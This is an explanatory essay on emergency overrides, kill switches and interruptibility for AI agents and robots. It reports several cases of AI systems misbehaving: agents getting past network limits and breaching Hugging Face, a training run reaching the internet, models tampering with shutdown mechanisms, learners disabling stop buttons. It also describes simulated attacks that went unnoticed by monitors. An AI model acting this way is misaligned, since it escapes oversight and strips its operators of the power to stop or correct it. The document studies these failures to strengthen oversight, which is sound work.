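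This helps when the right doctor doesn't yet know that anything is wrong, but if the system misses an emergency, everyone keeps their ordinary permissions. A hospital would therefore also want staff to be able to claim access themselves. If Wu and colleagues' system can't find a workable response or a substitute for whatever has failed, it enters a "disaster state" and disables all services. In the care robot, that would cut the phone line when the woman most needed it.

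### A false claim at the front door

For the care robot, the designer might give emergency access to the daughter, to a neighbour with a personal code, and to ambulance and fire crews through a code from their dispatcher. Any of them could unlock the door and use the robot's camera and loudspeaker for 20 minutes. The robot would keep a log and say aloud that someone had started emergency access.

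Someone other than the person who used the access must review the log. If only the daughter reads it, she could claim an emergency every evening to see who is visiting her mother, and nobody would notice. The mother should get a copy, and if she can't easily read it, so should somebody outside the family.

When the 20 minutes run out, the robot should ask whether the person still needs access, and lock the door only if nobody renews the access. If it locked the door without warning, it could shut out the paramedics while they fetched a stretcher.

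Suppose a man without a code shouts through the intercom that he can see the woman on the floor and the robot must let him in. The earlier figure of 20 units of harm for unlocking the door needlessly is plausible for an accidental false alarm, since there is rarely a burglar outside at that moment. But if the man is lying, he is outside and wants to get in, so suppose the harm is 500 units. If unlocking in a real emergency still averts 100 units, the threshold for unlocking rises from 17% to $500/600$, or about 83%.

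The robot can still act on what the man says by checking on the woman, which takes a few seconds and does no harm if he is lying. If she is fine, the door stays shut. If she is on the floor and doesn't answer, the robot calls an ambulance and her daughter, and either the dispatcher or the daughter can open the door. This will occasionally delay a passing nurse who could have helped at once, but that seems acceptable because otherwise the door would open to anyone with a convincing story.

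### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

A software agent's operator may be asleep or watching thousands of other agents, so developers use automatic monitors that alert on-call staff. The staff then decide whether to stop the agent.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the limits on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

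OpenAI announced a stricter procedure on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. When monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, it covers every use of tools.

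The rule makes stopping the default when people are slow or unsure. Without it, the agent keeps running until someone finds a good enough reason to stop it, so a longer investigation gives a dangerous agent more time. The rule also changes what the responders have to decide. In June they had found real suspicious activity, so they could hardly have called the alert false, even if they thought the activity was harmless.

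Suppose, with invented numbers, that one alert in 20 is real and that responders need two hours to be certain. A dangerous agent does 100 units of harm an hour, and a needless pause does 1. Pausing the agent after 30 minutes, instead of waiting for certainty, prevents 90 minutes of danger if the alert is real and wastes 90 minutes if it is false.

- Harm avoided per alert: $0.05\times1.5\times100=7.5$.
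- Cost of needless pauses per alert: $0.95\times1.5\times1\approx1.4$.

By the same reasoning, pausing at once would be even better. Waiting half an hour makes sense only if even a brief pause is disruptive, for example because a large training run has to be restarted, and if responders can clear many false alarms before the pause begins.

The agent may also have more than half an hour. OpenAI aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes after the monitors detect the activity, so close to an hour could pass before the pause. That would have been soon enough in the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. This is encouraging but fairly weak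 evidence, because OpenAI had expanded the monitors in response to that incident.

The rule also does nothing about an agent that never sets off an alert. Axios reports a test in which monitors at Anthropic, another AI developer, faced 40 specially designed simulated attacks ten times each. Half of the attacks went undetected all ten times, and the monitors caught only eight every time.

### The September run and Control Room

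In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a faulty network setting to reach a chatbot on the internet. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run continued until someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

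So staff apparently thought that because the run was still going, perhaps it should be, and this was a bigger problem than detection or the reviewer's response time. It can happen whenever a machine and a person can both operate the same switch, because each may leave the decision to the other.

The August rule was also only an instruction to people. If they did nothing, the agent kept running, as it would have without the rule. A true default would use a timer to stop the run after 30 minutes unless a named person had cleared the alert.

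OpenAI then paused some training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. In November it announced Control Room, a central service that can stop any research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job has an identification number, which the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before generating output. A monitoring system can order a stop without waiting for a person. Within 35 seconds, the model can no longer generate output for that job, even if the job's own code does nothing to stop it.

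Control Room is also *fail-closed*, which means that if the service itself breaks down, no job gets any output. Stopping is the default here because it happens even if nobody acts. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a report in Russian, adds that this already applied to research on frontier models and would soon cover the rest.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the order to stop arrives. In September, the long delay was in giving the order. Control Room should shorten that delay if the monitors can be trusted to give the order themselves. However, OpenAI has not published independent tests, how many jobs it has stopped or how many alerts were false.

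When customers use Astra, the user may be the one who ends a pause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review the agent's action before the task continues, while a task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops. Asking the user makes sense if the agent may have misunderstood an instruction to delete files, since she knows what she meant. Her review offers no protection if she wants the agent to break into someone's network, and even an honest user may approve the action without reading it because she wants the task finished.

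### Keeping a weaker model ready

A fail-closed switch does fairly little harm in a laboratory, where an experiment can wait. If hospitals use an AI model to adjust drug doses, shutting it down could kill people. Governments may also have to decide whether to shut down a model that people depend on. The Next Web (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a general-purpose model to be withdrawn from the EU market.

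*Safe fallback* is a proposal to make such a shutdown less harmful. Regulators would require AI providers to keep weaker but more trustworthy models ready, much as hospitals must have backup power. A provider that had to withdraw a dangerous model could then switch its customers to a safer one.

Suppose a company uses a new model to detect cyberattacks, and the model's provider learns that copies of the model are colluding to launch one. The provider notifies its customers, sends their requests to an older model and adapts the instructions to suit the older model. The company puts human security experts on call to make up for the older model's weaknesses. The provider and the company have rehearsed these steps, and they return to the new model only after the provider has found and fixed the fault.

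The threshold formula shows why this would make a dangerous model easier to withdraw. Suppose withdrawing the model prevents 1,000 units of harm if it is dangerous, and an abrupt shutdown causes 1,000 units of harm if it isn't. The provider should withdraw it only if the probability of danger is above 50%. If a fallback reduces the harm from shutdown to 50 units, the threshold falls to $50/1050$, or about 5%.

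Regulation is probably necessary because a provider pays for the fallback, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. The fallback could cost a lot if some services can't tolerate even a few seconds of interruption, because computers would have to be kept ready with the older model loaded. A student who uses a chatbot as a tutor can wait a day, so a sensible rule would cover only some uses.

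The older model may have the same fault, for instance if the same malicious prompt works on both. If there is a 30% chance of this, the expected benefit of switching falls from 1,000 units to 700, and the threshold rises only to about 7%. Switching is still worthwhile, but the provider also needs a plan for when it doesn't help. The last model that everyone trusts may eventually be too old to do the work, and a narrow program or a human team might then be a better fallback. None of this stops a dangerous model already running on servers outside the provider's control.

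The care robot's manufacturer could use the same approach if it found a dangerous fault in the latest version of the default policy. It could return 10,000 robots to last year's version overnight. The robots would do laundry more slowly for a few weeks, but they could still call an ambulance for the women who depend on them.

### Limits on remote operators

A remote operator can move a robotaxi out of an ambulance's way, but may also be able to make it do something dangerous. A November 2026 Streetsblog article argued that these operators should have defined powers "rather than an open-ended ability to make anything happen". Under its proposal, regulators would know which actions an operator may authorise, how the company logs them and how quickly it can withdraw the authority. The article recommended that NHTSA include this in the performance standards it is developing for automated vehicles.

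At a dark traffic signal, for example, a self-driving car's remote operator might be able to confirm that the power is out, suggest a route or tell the car to pull over, but not switch off its collision avoidance. The car would then still brake for a pedestrian the operator hadn't noticed on the video.

Limits also reduce what a hacker can do with a stolen account. If an account can direct one car at a time and each instruction takes a minute, the hacker can direct at most ten cars in ten minutes. An unlimited account could send all 1,000 cars in a fleet to the same bridge, so an order to the whole fleet should need two people, except perhaps an order to pull over and park.

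Logging is easy to justify because it doesn't slow anyone down. Fixed powers are harder to get right, since some emergencies will call for an action that isn't on the list. Break-glass access would help. An operator could invoke wider powers for one car for five minutes, and a supervisor would get an alert at once. The authority also needs to end safely. If it is withdrawn while the car is halfway across an intersection, the car should finish crossing before it stops.

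### Whether people are a good check

Most of these arrangements depend on a person noticing when the machine is wrong, and an experiment on fire evacuation gives some reason to doubt that people will.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room, and navigated badly for half of them. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When a volunteer came out of the room, the robot pointed to a different exit from the one they had come in through. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that the team had expected some people to trust the robot, but not everyone.

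The result is striking, but 13 people is a small sample. Even if a fifth of all people would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it fail, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 13 refused. Following the robot also wasn't clearly a mistake, since a building's robot may well be programmed with the location of an exit that a visitor doesn't know about. A smaller follow-up trial is more worrying because the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave by the door they had come in through.

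Later evidence is mixed. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that some studies find that trust depends on how well a robot performs, while others find that people quickly come to trust automated systems too much. In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) reports that people tend to rely on robots when they should not. Wagner also worked on the 2016 experiment, so this is not an independent replication.

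If people do defer to robots, their approval carries little information. Suppose there is a 9% chance that the woman has really fallen, and the robot asks her daughter to confirm. If the daughter confirms 98% of real falls and only 10% of false alarms, her "yes" raises the probability to about 49%. If she trusts the robot and also confirms 90% of false alarms, her "yes" raises it only to just under 10%. In both cases, the log would record that a human approved the robot's action.

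The daughter is more useful if the robot asks her for information it doesn't have. Her app could show her the camera image and ask what she sees before it shows her the robot's conclusion. Robinette and colleagues recommend that robots in dangerous situations either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. Only the second is realistic, and it requires a separate monitor, because a robot with a faulty camera may not detect the fault.

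The experiment is weaker evidence about whether people would stop a robot, because nobody in it had a stop button. But a volunteer who follows a robot towards a dark room seems unlikely to press one. A manufacturer could test this by staging false alarms in which the robot does something plainly wrong, and counting how many people stop it.

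## What the learned policy learns from being overridden

A robot that keeps learning while it works also learns from its emergency stops. A run that someone stops usually earns less reward than one that finishes, so the learning algorithm lowers the value it assigns to whatever led up to the stop, which could be a place, a time of day or a person. If the woman's daughter often stops the care robot as it carries laundry past her sleeping mother, the robot may learn to do the washing only when the daughter is out.

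*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important. The paper also warns of a more serious problem, that an agent could learn to disable its stop button.

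### Safe interruptibility

An agent is *safely interruptible* if it learns, in the long run, the same behaviour as if nobody had ever interrupted it. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, not as an event in the world around it. Their scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function $I(h)$ determines whether to interrupt after a history $h$, for example because someone has pressed the button.
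- The interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ chooses the actions during the interruption, such as backing away from the stairs.
- The schedule $\theta_t$ sets the probability that an interruption takes effect at time $t$.

If $\pi$ is the learned policy, the agent takes action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

The schedule $\theta_t$ is the chance that pressing the button works, not how often people press it. Whenever $\theta_t$ is below 1, the agent sometimes ignores the button, which lets it keep exploring. If someone stopped the robot every time it reached a doorway, it would never learn what going through was worth. The proofs also require it to try every action in every state infinitely often.

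The learned policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a schedule rising to 1 for which

$$V^{*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\to 0.$$

Here $h_t$ is the history the interrupted agent has actually been through. $V^{*}$ is the best policy's expected reward from then on without interruptions, and $V^{\pi}$ is the learned policy's. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero.

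One schedule that satisfies the exploration condition has the agent act at random with probability $c/\log t$ and sets $\theta_t=1-c'/\log t$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. Suppose $c'=1$ and the robot makes ten decisions a second. It would still ignore the stop button 7% of the time after a million decisions, or about 28 hours, and 5% of the time after three years. A smaller $c'$ makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. Another schedule uses $1-c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to the current state. With $c'=1$, the failure rate falls to 1% after 10,000 visits. Neither schedule is acceptable for a stop button in a frail person's home, so a manufacturer would have to do this part of the learning in simulation.

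### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target computed from the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

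The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whatever the agent does there, which makes it *off-policy*. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, so it is *on-policy*.

Suppose the care robot can reach the washing machine through a doorway. Getting to the doorway earns nothing in itself. Once there, continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and someone stops the robot there half the time. With a discount of 0.9, the two algorithms value the route differently:

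- Q-learning: $0.9\times\max(10,0)=9$.
- Sarsa: $0.9\times(0.5\times10+0.5\times0)=4.5$.

If a detour that avoids the doorway is worth 7, the Q-learning robot still uses the doorway, while the Sarsa robot takes the detour. The Sarsa robot would take the detour whenever people stopped it more than about 22% of the time.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it explores enough, and that standard Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa with a small change to its update, which uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy when an interruption overrides the next action. This brings the value of the doorway route back up to 9.

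This indifference lowers the Q-learning robot's reward. It estimates the doorway route's value at 9 but gets 4.5 on average, when the detour would have given it 7. Safe interruptibility requires this loss, because the agent has to act as though nobody will ever stop it again.

The result also depends on the software recording the action the robot executed rather than the one the policy proposed. Suppose the policy proposes "continue" in the doorway, the override stops the robot, and the software records a reward of 0 for "continue" instead of "stop". The estimate for "continue" then averages 5, the doorway route is worth 4.5, and the Q-learning robot takes the detour too.

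### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't limit how much an agent avoids interruptions in its first month or its first year. The proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. A home doesn't satisfy this, since nothing the robot does will take it back to the state before the woman broke her hip. (Orseau and Armstrong prove the weaker version for an idealised agent in any deterministic computable world, but no computer could run that agent.)

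Short runs provide only weak evidence about what a policy learns from being overridden. In *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, Möhn had both algorithms balance a pole on a cart and interrupted them whenever the cart moved too far to the right. Möhn first concluded that both learned to stay further left, but withdrew that conclusion after corrections made the data much less clear. In some runs, the interrupted learners moved further right.

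A larger gap is that Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all *policy-gradient* methods can be repaired easily. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly according to the rewards that follow, and they include PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common way to train robots. Because they learn from the rewards their own behaviour produces, stops affect them much as they affect Sarsa.

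They also assume that the designer has chosen the right reward, so the robot has nothing to learn about the task from being stopped. In practice, stops often contain information about how to do the task. If the daughter stops the robot because it is about to pull a rug from under her mother, and the reward doesn't cover rugs, a safely interruptible robot will try the same thing the next day.

Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the robot passes the top of the stairs 100 times, and someone stops it 30 of those times because it is about to fall. If the manufacturer deletes those 30 runs, the remaining 70 all end well, and the next version of the policy will treat the stairs as safe.

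Orseau and Armstrong note that an agent should prepare for a planned stop without resisting it, and that this may need a completely different solution. If the robot shuts down at 2 a.m. every night, for example, it should not be halfway down the hall with a full basket at 1:59.

### The tests and proposals of 2017

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the prediction on a small grid. An agent had to walk down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing one point per step. One tile in the corridor had a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode, which lasted up to 100 steps. The agent could prevent this by first making a detour to step on a button.

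A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy method descended from Q-learning, ignored it. Rainbow ignored the button only after the researchers changed their software to record the action the agent executed rather than the one it had proposed. They also turned off a common speed-up that learns from several steps at once, because it makes Rainbow partly on-policy. The result agrees with the theory, but it comes from one tiny environment and two algorithms that differ in many ways, and the researchers dropped the worst quarter of the training runs.

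Another of their grids shows the disadvantage of off-policy learning. The agent could drink some whisky for 5 points on its way to a gold coin worth 50, but the whisky made it act at random 90% of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated the value of drinking as if it would walk straight to the gold afterwards. A version with Sarsa's update learned to avoid the whisky. An algorithm that disregards interruptions may therefore also disregard real weaknesses in how the robot behaves.

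When several agents learn together, one can learn from another's interruptions. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. Adam's controls still work, but he is afraid to use them when he needs to slow down for snow.

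Several agents learning together are rarely guaranteed to converge to the best policy, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced that requirement with two conditions. Agents must still explore everything, and how an agent updates its estimates after a given state and action must not depend on the probability of interruption. Q-learning meets the second condition if every agent can see what all the others did. If each sees only its own actions, Q-learning can fail this condition even in very simple games. The proposed fix is to signal each interruption to the agents and discard the affected observations. Even then, interruptions can make some situations more common in training, which may favour one stable pattern of driving over another.

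*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes hiding the interruption from the agent. When someone presses the button, a person steers the physical robot by remote control while the learning agent keeps earning reward in a simulation. After the button is released, a frozen copy of the agent drives the robot back to work. The learning agent leaves the simulation only once the robot reaches a state with the highest reward it has ever received.

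They tried this on a grid where the agent earned points by staying in one cell and could disable the button.

| Training and test condition | Total reward | Disables the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | no |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | no |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | yes |
| Simulation and gradual return | 9,967 | no |
| Simulation and immediate return | 9,758 | no |

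When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being outside the work cell, the agent with an immediate return disabled the button every time. The agent with a gradual return did not learn to disable it, so the gradual return seems to matter.

In the third row, the remote control probably moved the agent without recording the moves as the agent's own actions, so the interruption looked to the agent like part of its environment. The result therefore probably doesn't contradict Orseau and Armstrong, even though the agent used Q-learning.

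Riedl and Harrison offer no formal proof, and a grid is trivially easy to simulate. In the woman's flat, the simulation would have to include her. If it made the work easier than in reality, the robot could learn to get itself interrupted. A robot that could inspect its own software would also void the safety argument. (Agents that plan around the switch raise further problems.)

### Overrides that disturb a policy's memory

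Later guidance focuses more on the override mechanism itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent's actions, without the agent being able to tamper with the controls. It advises developers to build overrides outside the agent's reasoning loop. This protects the override, but if developers later train the agent on the interrupted runs, the interruptions can still change what it learns.

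An override can also affect a policy after training, if the policy has a memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated drone that had to reach a destination among ten other moving aircraft. The destination was visible for only five steps out of every 45, so the drone's network had to keep it in memory. While another controller had command, the network kept updating its memory from a flight path its own outputs hadn't produced.

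The researchers flew each scenario twice, once with an override and once without. To rule out crashes caused by a bad rescue, they excluded pairs in which either drone crashed during the override or within 15 steps of regaining control. With a standard network, the interrupted flight later crashed and the uninterrupted one did not in 15% of the remaining pairs.

The memory itself was part of the cause, since copying it from an interrupted drone into its twin, without changing the twin's position, raised the twin's collision rate by 4.6%. Long overrides did the most damage. With a single override of 20 steps, or two seconds, about 48% of all pairs ended with the interrupted drone failing its mission and its twin succeeding. With four overrides of five steps each, the figure was about 30%. Wiping the memory after each override made collisions more common, because it also erased useful information.

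Conrad and colleagues reduced failures after overrides by giving the network two extra inputs: its last proposed action and a flag showing whether another controller had replaced that action. They tried three ways of feeding these inputs into the network. Collisions after an override fell from 15% to between 4% and 6%, and ruined missions fell from 23% to between 7% and 14%. Performance on uninterrupted flights did not drop.

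In a further test, a person took over once per flight, and the share of ruined missions fell from about 65% to between 21% and 25%. That test had one operator and 40 flights per design, and the main simulation was two-dimensional. But the remedy is easy to add, and a care robot could use it. If its backup controller sets down the laundry basket, a flag would at least signal to the main network that its memory of holding the basket may be out of date.

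### When the backup always comes to the rescue

Overrides can also teach a policy to take risks. Suppose the care robot earns 10 points for a fast delivery and 8 for a slow one, and one fast delivery in five ends in a crash with a penalty of 100. Without a backup, a fast delivery is worth $10-0.2\times100=-10$ on average, so the robot learns to go slowly. With a backup that prevents every crash but loses 1 point to delay each time it steps in, a fast delivery is worth $10-0.2\times1=9.8$, so the robot learns to rush. If the backup's laser scanner then fails, the robot crashes on about one trip in five.

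What the policy learns from an override depends partly on which action the algorithm credits afterwards. Suppose the policy proposes rushing round a corner, which it currently values at 10. The backup slows the robot down, and the result is worth 8.

| What the algorithm credits | New value of rushing | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The executed action | 10 | keeps proposing to rush |
| The proposed action, with the actual result | 8 | has no reason to prefer going slowly |
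| The proposed action, with a penalty of 5 | 3 | learns to slow down |

The first rule made Q-learning safely interruptible, but it is harmful here because the robot never gets to rush round the corner and so never corrects its estimate.

Three well-known designs handle this choice differently. In *shielding*, a component derived from formal safety rules blocks or replaces any action that would break them. The learner assigns the reward to the executed action, and the designer can also penalise the rejected action or give it the same reward as its replacement. Without a penalty, the policy may never stop proposing unsafe actions, so removing the shield would be unsafe.

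*Recovery RL* trains a second network to estimate the risk of breaking a safety constraint and switches to a recovery policy when the risk is too high. According to *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), when the recovery policy takes over, Recovery RL records the action the task policy proposed, as if it had led to the outcome. The task policy therefore learns as if the recovery policy were part of its environment.

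The *Neural Simplex Architecture* adds retraining to the two-controller Simplex design. While the backup is in control, the network trains further, with a penalty for commands that could lead to an unrecoverable state. The network can regain control once its commands are safe again.

| Design | Action credited after an override | Does the default policy keep learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | executed action, with an optional penalty for the rejected one | yes, during training |
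| Recovery RL | proposed action, with the actual result | yes, during training |
| Neural Simplex | proposed action, with a penalty | yes, including after deployment |

Retraining a network while it is in service doesn't weaken the safety proof for Simplex, because the proof doesn't rely on the network. Retraining can still change any behaviour the proof doesn't cover. A robot that has learned to take corners slowly may also have become worse at handling wet laundry, and nobody will have tested the new version.

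### Learning from successful rescues

Daneshmand and colleagues propose SafeExplorer, a method meant to make a policy less dependent on its backup. They tested it on three simulated walking machines, HalfCheetah (a two-dimensional runner with two legs), Ant (a four-legged body) and Go1 (a model of a commercial robot dog). When a machine's height or tilt left a safe range, a recovery controller trained in advance tried to stand it upright again.

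PPO assumes that the policy it is updating chose all the actions in the data, which is false whenever the recovery controller acts. SafeExplorer therefore *masks* those steps. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the safe range and $G$ is the total reward of a run, it changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,G\sum_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal{R}}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

The sum leaves out the recovery controller's actions because they don't depend on the policy's parameters. Conrad and colleagues similarly masked overridden steps in PPO.

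Masking, however, does not make an agent safely interruptible. The reward $G$ still includes what happened during and after the override, so any reward lost to the override counts against the actions that led to it. In the doorway example, a masked learner would value the route at 4.5 and take the detour. That is a good result when the override prevents a fall, because the robot should learn to avoid needing rescue.

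With masking, the policy also doesn't learn to recover by itself, so SafeExplorer trains it to imitate the recovery controller, using only successful rescues. The table gives the number of falls during training, averaged over ten runs. The researchers built the second and third methods into PPO with the same recovery controller to compare rules for assigning credit.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
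|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a backup | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Credit the proposed action, as in Recovery RL | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| The same, with a fixed penalty of 1 for each recovery step | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

The fixed penalty gave no reliable benefit, and Go1 had three times as many falls with it. A penalty works in the corner example because it is large enough to change which action looks best, but a designer can't always know how large the penalty needs to be.

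Ant is the most informative case because its recovery controller was unreliable, completing only 70% to 91% of its rescues in a check on one run. Ant fell more often under both methods that credited the proposed action than under PPO with no backup.

Running the trained policies with the backup switched off is the most direct check for carelessness. In this test on Ant, SafeExplorer's policy earned a reward of 3,124 and fell 90 times. PPO's policy earned 299 and fell 939 times, and the policies that had credited the proposed action earned less than 100. On Go1, SafeExplorer's policy earned less without the backup than with it, so it still relied on the backup.

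Selective imitation seems to explain most of the success on Ant. Versions without it reached the researchers' target reward in at most two of ten runs, while the full method reached it in all ten. On HalfCheetah, masking alone gave the lowest reward of any version tested.

These results all come from simulation, and the recovery controller had to be trained first and fell during that training. If those falls are counted against a single training run, the improvement over PPO shrinks from 255 times to 21 on HalfCheetah, from 43 times to 2 on Ant, and from 21 times to about 3 on Go1. The comparison also isn't a fair test of Recovery RL, because its rule was designed for an off-policy algorithm and PPO is on-policy. A bad enough recovery controller is worse than none. On another simulated walker, poor ones led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone.

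### Which overrides should leave a trace

The care robot needs different learning rules for different overrides. When its backup brakes in front of a wall, the policy should learn to stay farther from walls, so it makes sense to penalise the policy or train it to imitate the backup. When the daughter stops the robot to get past it in the hallway, the policy should learn nothing about her, so the software should credit the executed action and use a safely interruptible algorithm.

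A stop that reveals a mistake in the reward, as with the rug, needs a third response. The robot should report it to the manufacturer, who can then add rugs to the reward. The robot can't reliably identify which case it is in from the stop alone, so its log should record what triggered each override, and its app could ask the daughter why she pressed the button. Before releasing an update trained on those logs, the manufacturer should run the new policy in simulation with the backup switched off and count the crashes.

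## Incentives to cause or prevent the switch

A robot that learns by trial and error has to go through an override before it can learn to avoid one, but an agent that plans ahead can predict the first override and prevent it. Safe interruptibility does little to stop such planning, because it only keeps past interruptions from changing what an agent learns.

Suppose the care robot can plan a day ahead, and its model of the flat predicts that the smoke alarm will switch it into an emergency mode in which it gets no reward for laundry. Its best plan for the laundry might then include taking the battery out of the alarm, even if nobody trained it to do so. This kind of worry, raised in *Corrigibility*, is no longer purely theoretical. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites experiments in which some current AI models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, though Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting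 the shutdown problem*, notes that clearer instructions removed much of this behaviour.

### Two goals and a button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form. An agent takes one action, people press a button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a second action. The agent maximises the average of a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a score. If nobody presses the button, the normal function $U_N$ applies. If somebody does, a second function $U_S$ applies, which rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues want the combined design to meet five requirements:

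1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues $U_N$.

Simply joining the utility functions for normal and emergency operation fails because the robot can have an incentive to disable the switch between them. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the robot, emergency operation is worth 2, and the switch has a 50% chance of firing. If disabling the switch reduces its utility by 1, the robot can expect 9 from disabling it and 6 from leaving it alone.

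- Leaving the switch alone is worth $0.5\times10+0.5\times2=6$.
- Disabling it is worth $10-1=9$.

The robot disables the switch, though it would have obeyed if the switch had fired. A test that only presses the button and observes the response would therefore not reveal the problem.

A designer could give the robot a bonus in the emergency branch. The table shows the resulting value of each choice if setting off the switch subtracts 0.5 from the robot's reward.

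| Bonus | Leave it alone | Disable it | Set it off | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 | disable it |
| 8 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | leave it alone |
| 10 | 11 | 9 | 11.5 | set it off |

Any bonus between 6 and 9 works at these costs. But if disabling the switch and setting it off each cost only 0.1, the bonus has to be between 7.8 and 8.2. A more capable robot will probably find ways to interfere at lower cost, so its designer has to set the bonus more precisely.

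Too large a bonus may be the more dangerous mistake. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm so that people press it. An emergency mode adds another danger because its trigger responds to real events, which the agent could cause. For example, the easiest way to set off a smoke alarm is to burn some toast, but if the designer adds a second sensor to rule out toast, the easiest way left may be to start a fire.

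(One proposal accepts an incentive to cause the switch. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggests making shutdown the agent's goal, so that an agent that escapes control and reaches its off button will press it and do nothing else. Goldstein considers the risk that it would manipulate people into shutting it down, and argues that this is not so serious. Whatever the merits for shutdown, a robot that seeks rescues would be a menace.)

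### Utility indifference

A fixed bonus of 8 also stops working when circumstances change. If a new washing machine raises the value of normal operation from 10 to 30, the robot again gains by disabling the switch.

*Utility indifference*, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, makes the agent recalculate the bonus itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the bonus after a first action $a_1$ is

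$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

The first term gives the agent the utility it could have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it would expect from the emergency branch without the bonus. In the example this gives $10-2=8$, and with the new washing machine it gives 28. Both branches always have the same expected utility, so the agent won't give up anything to make one of them more likely. Once someone presses the button, the bonus is fixed and the agent can do better only by pursuing $U_S$.

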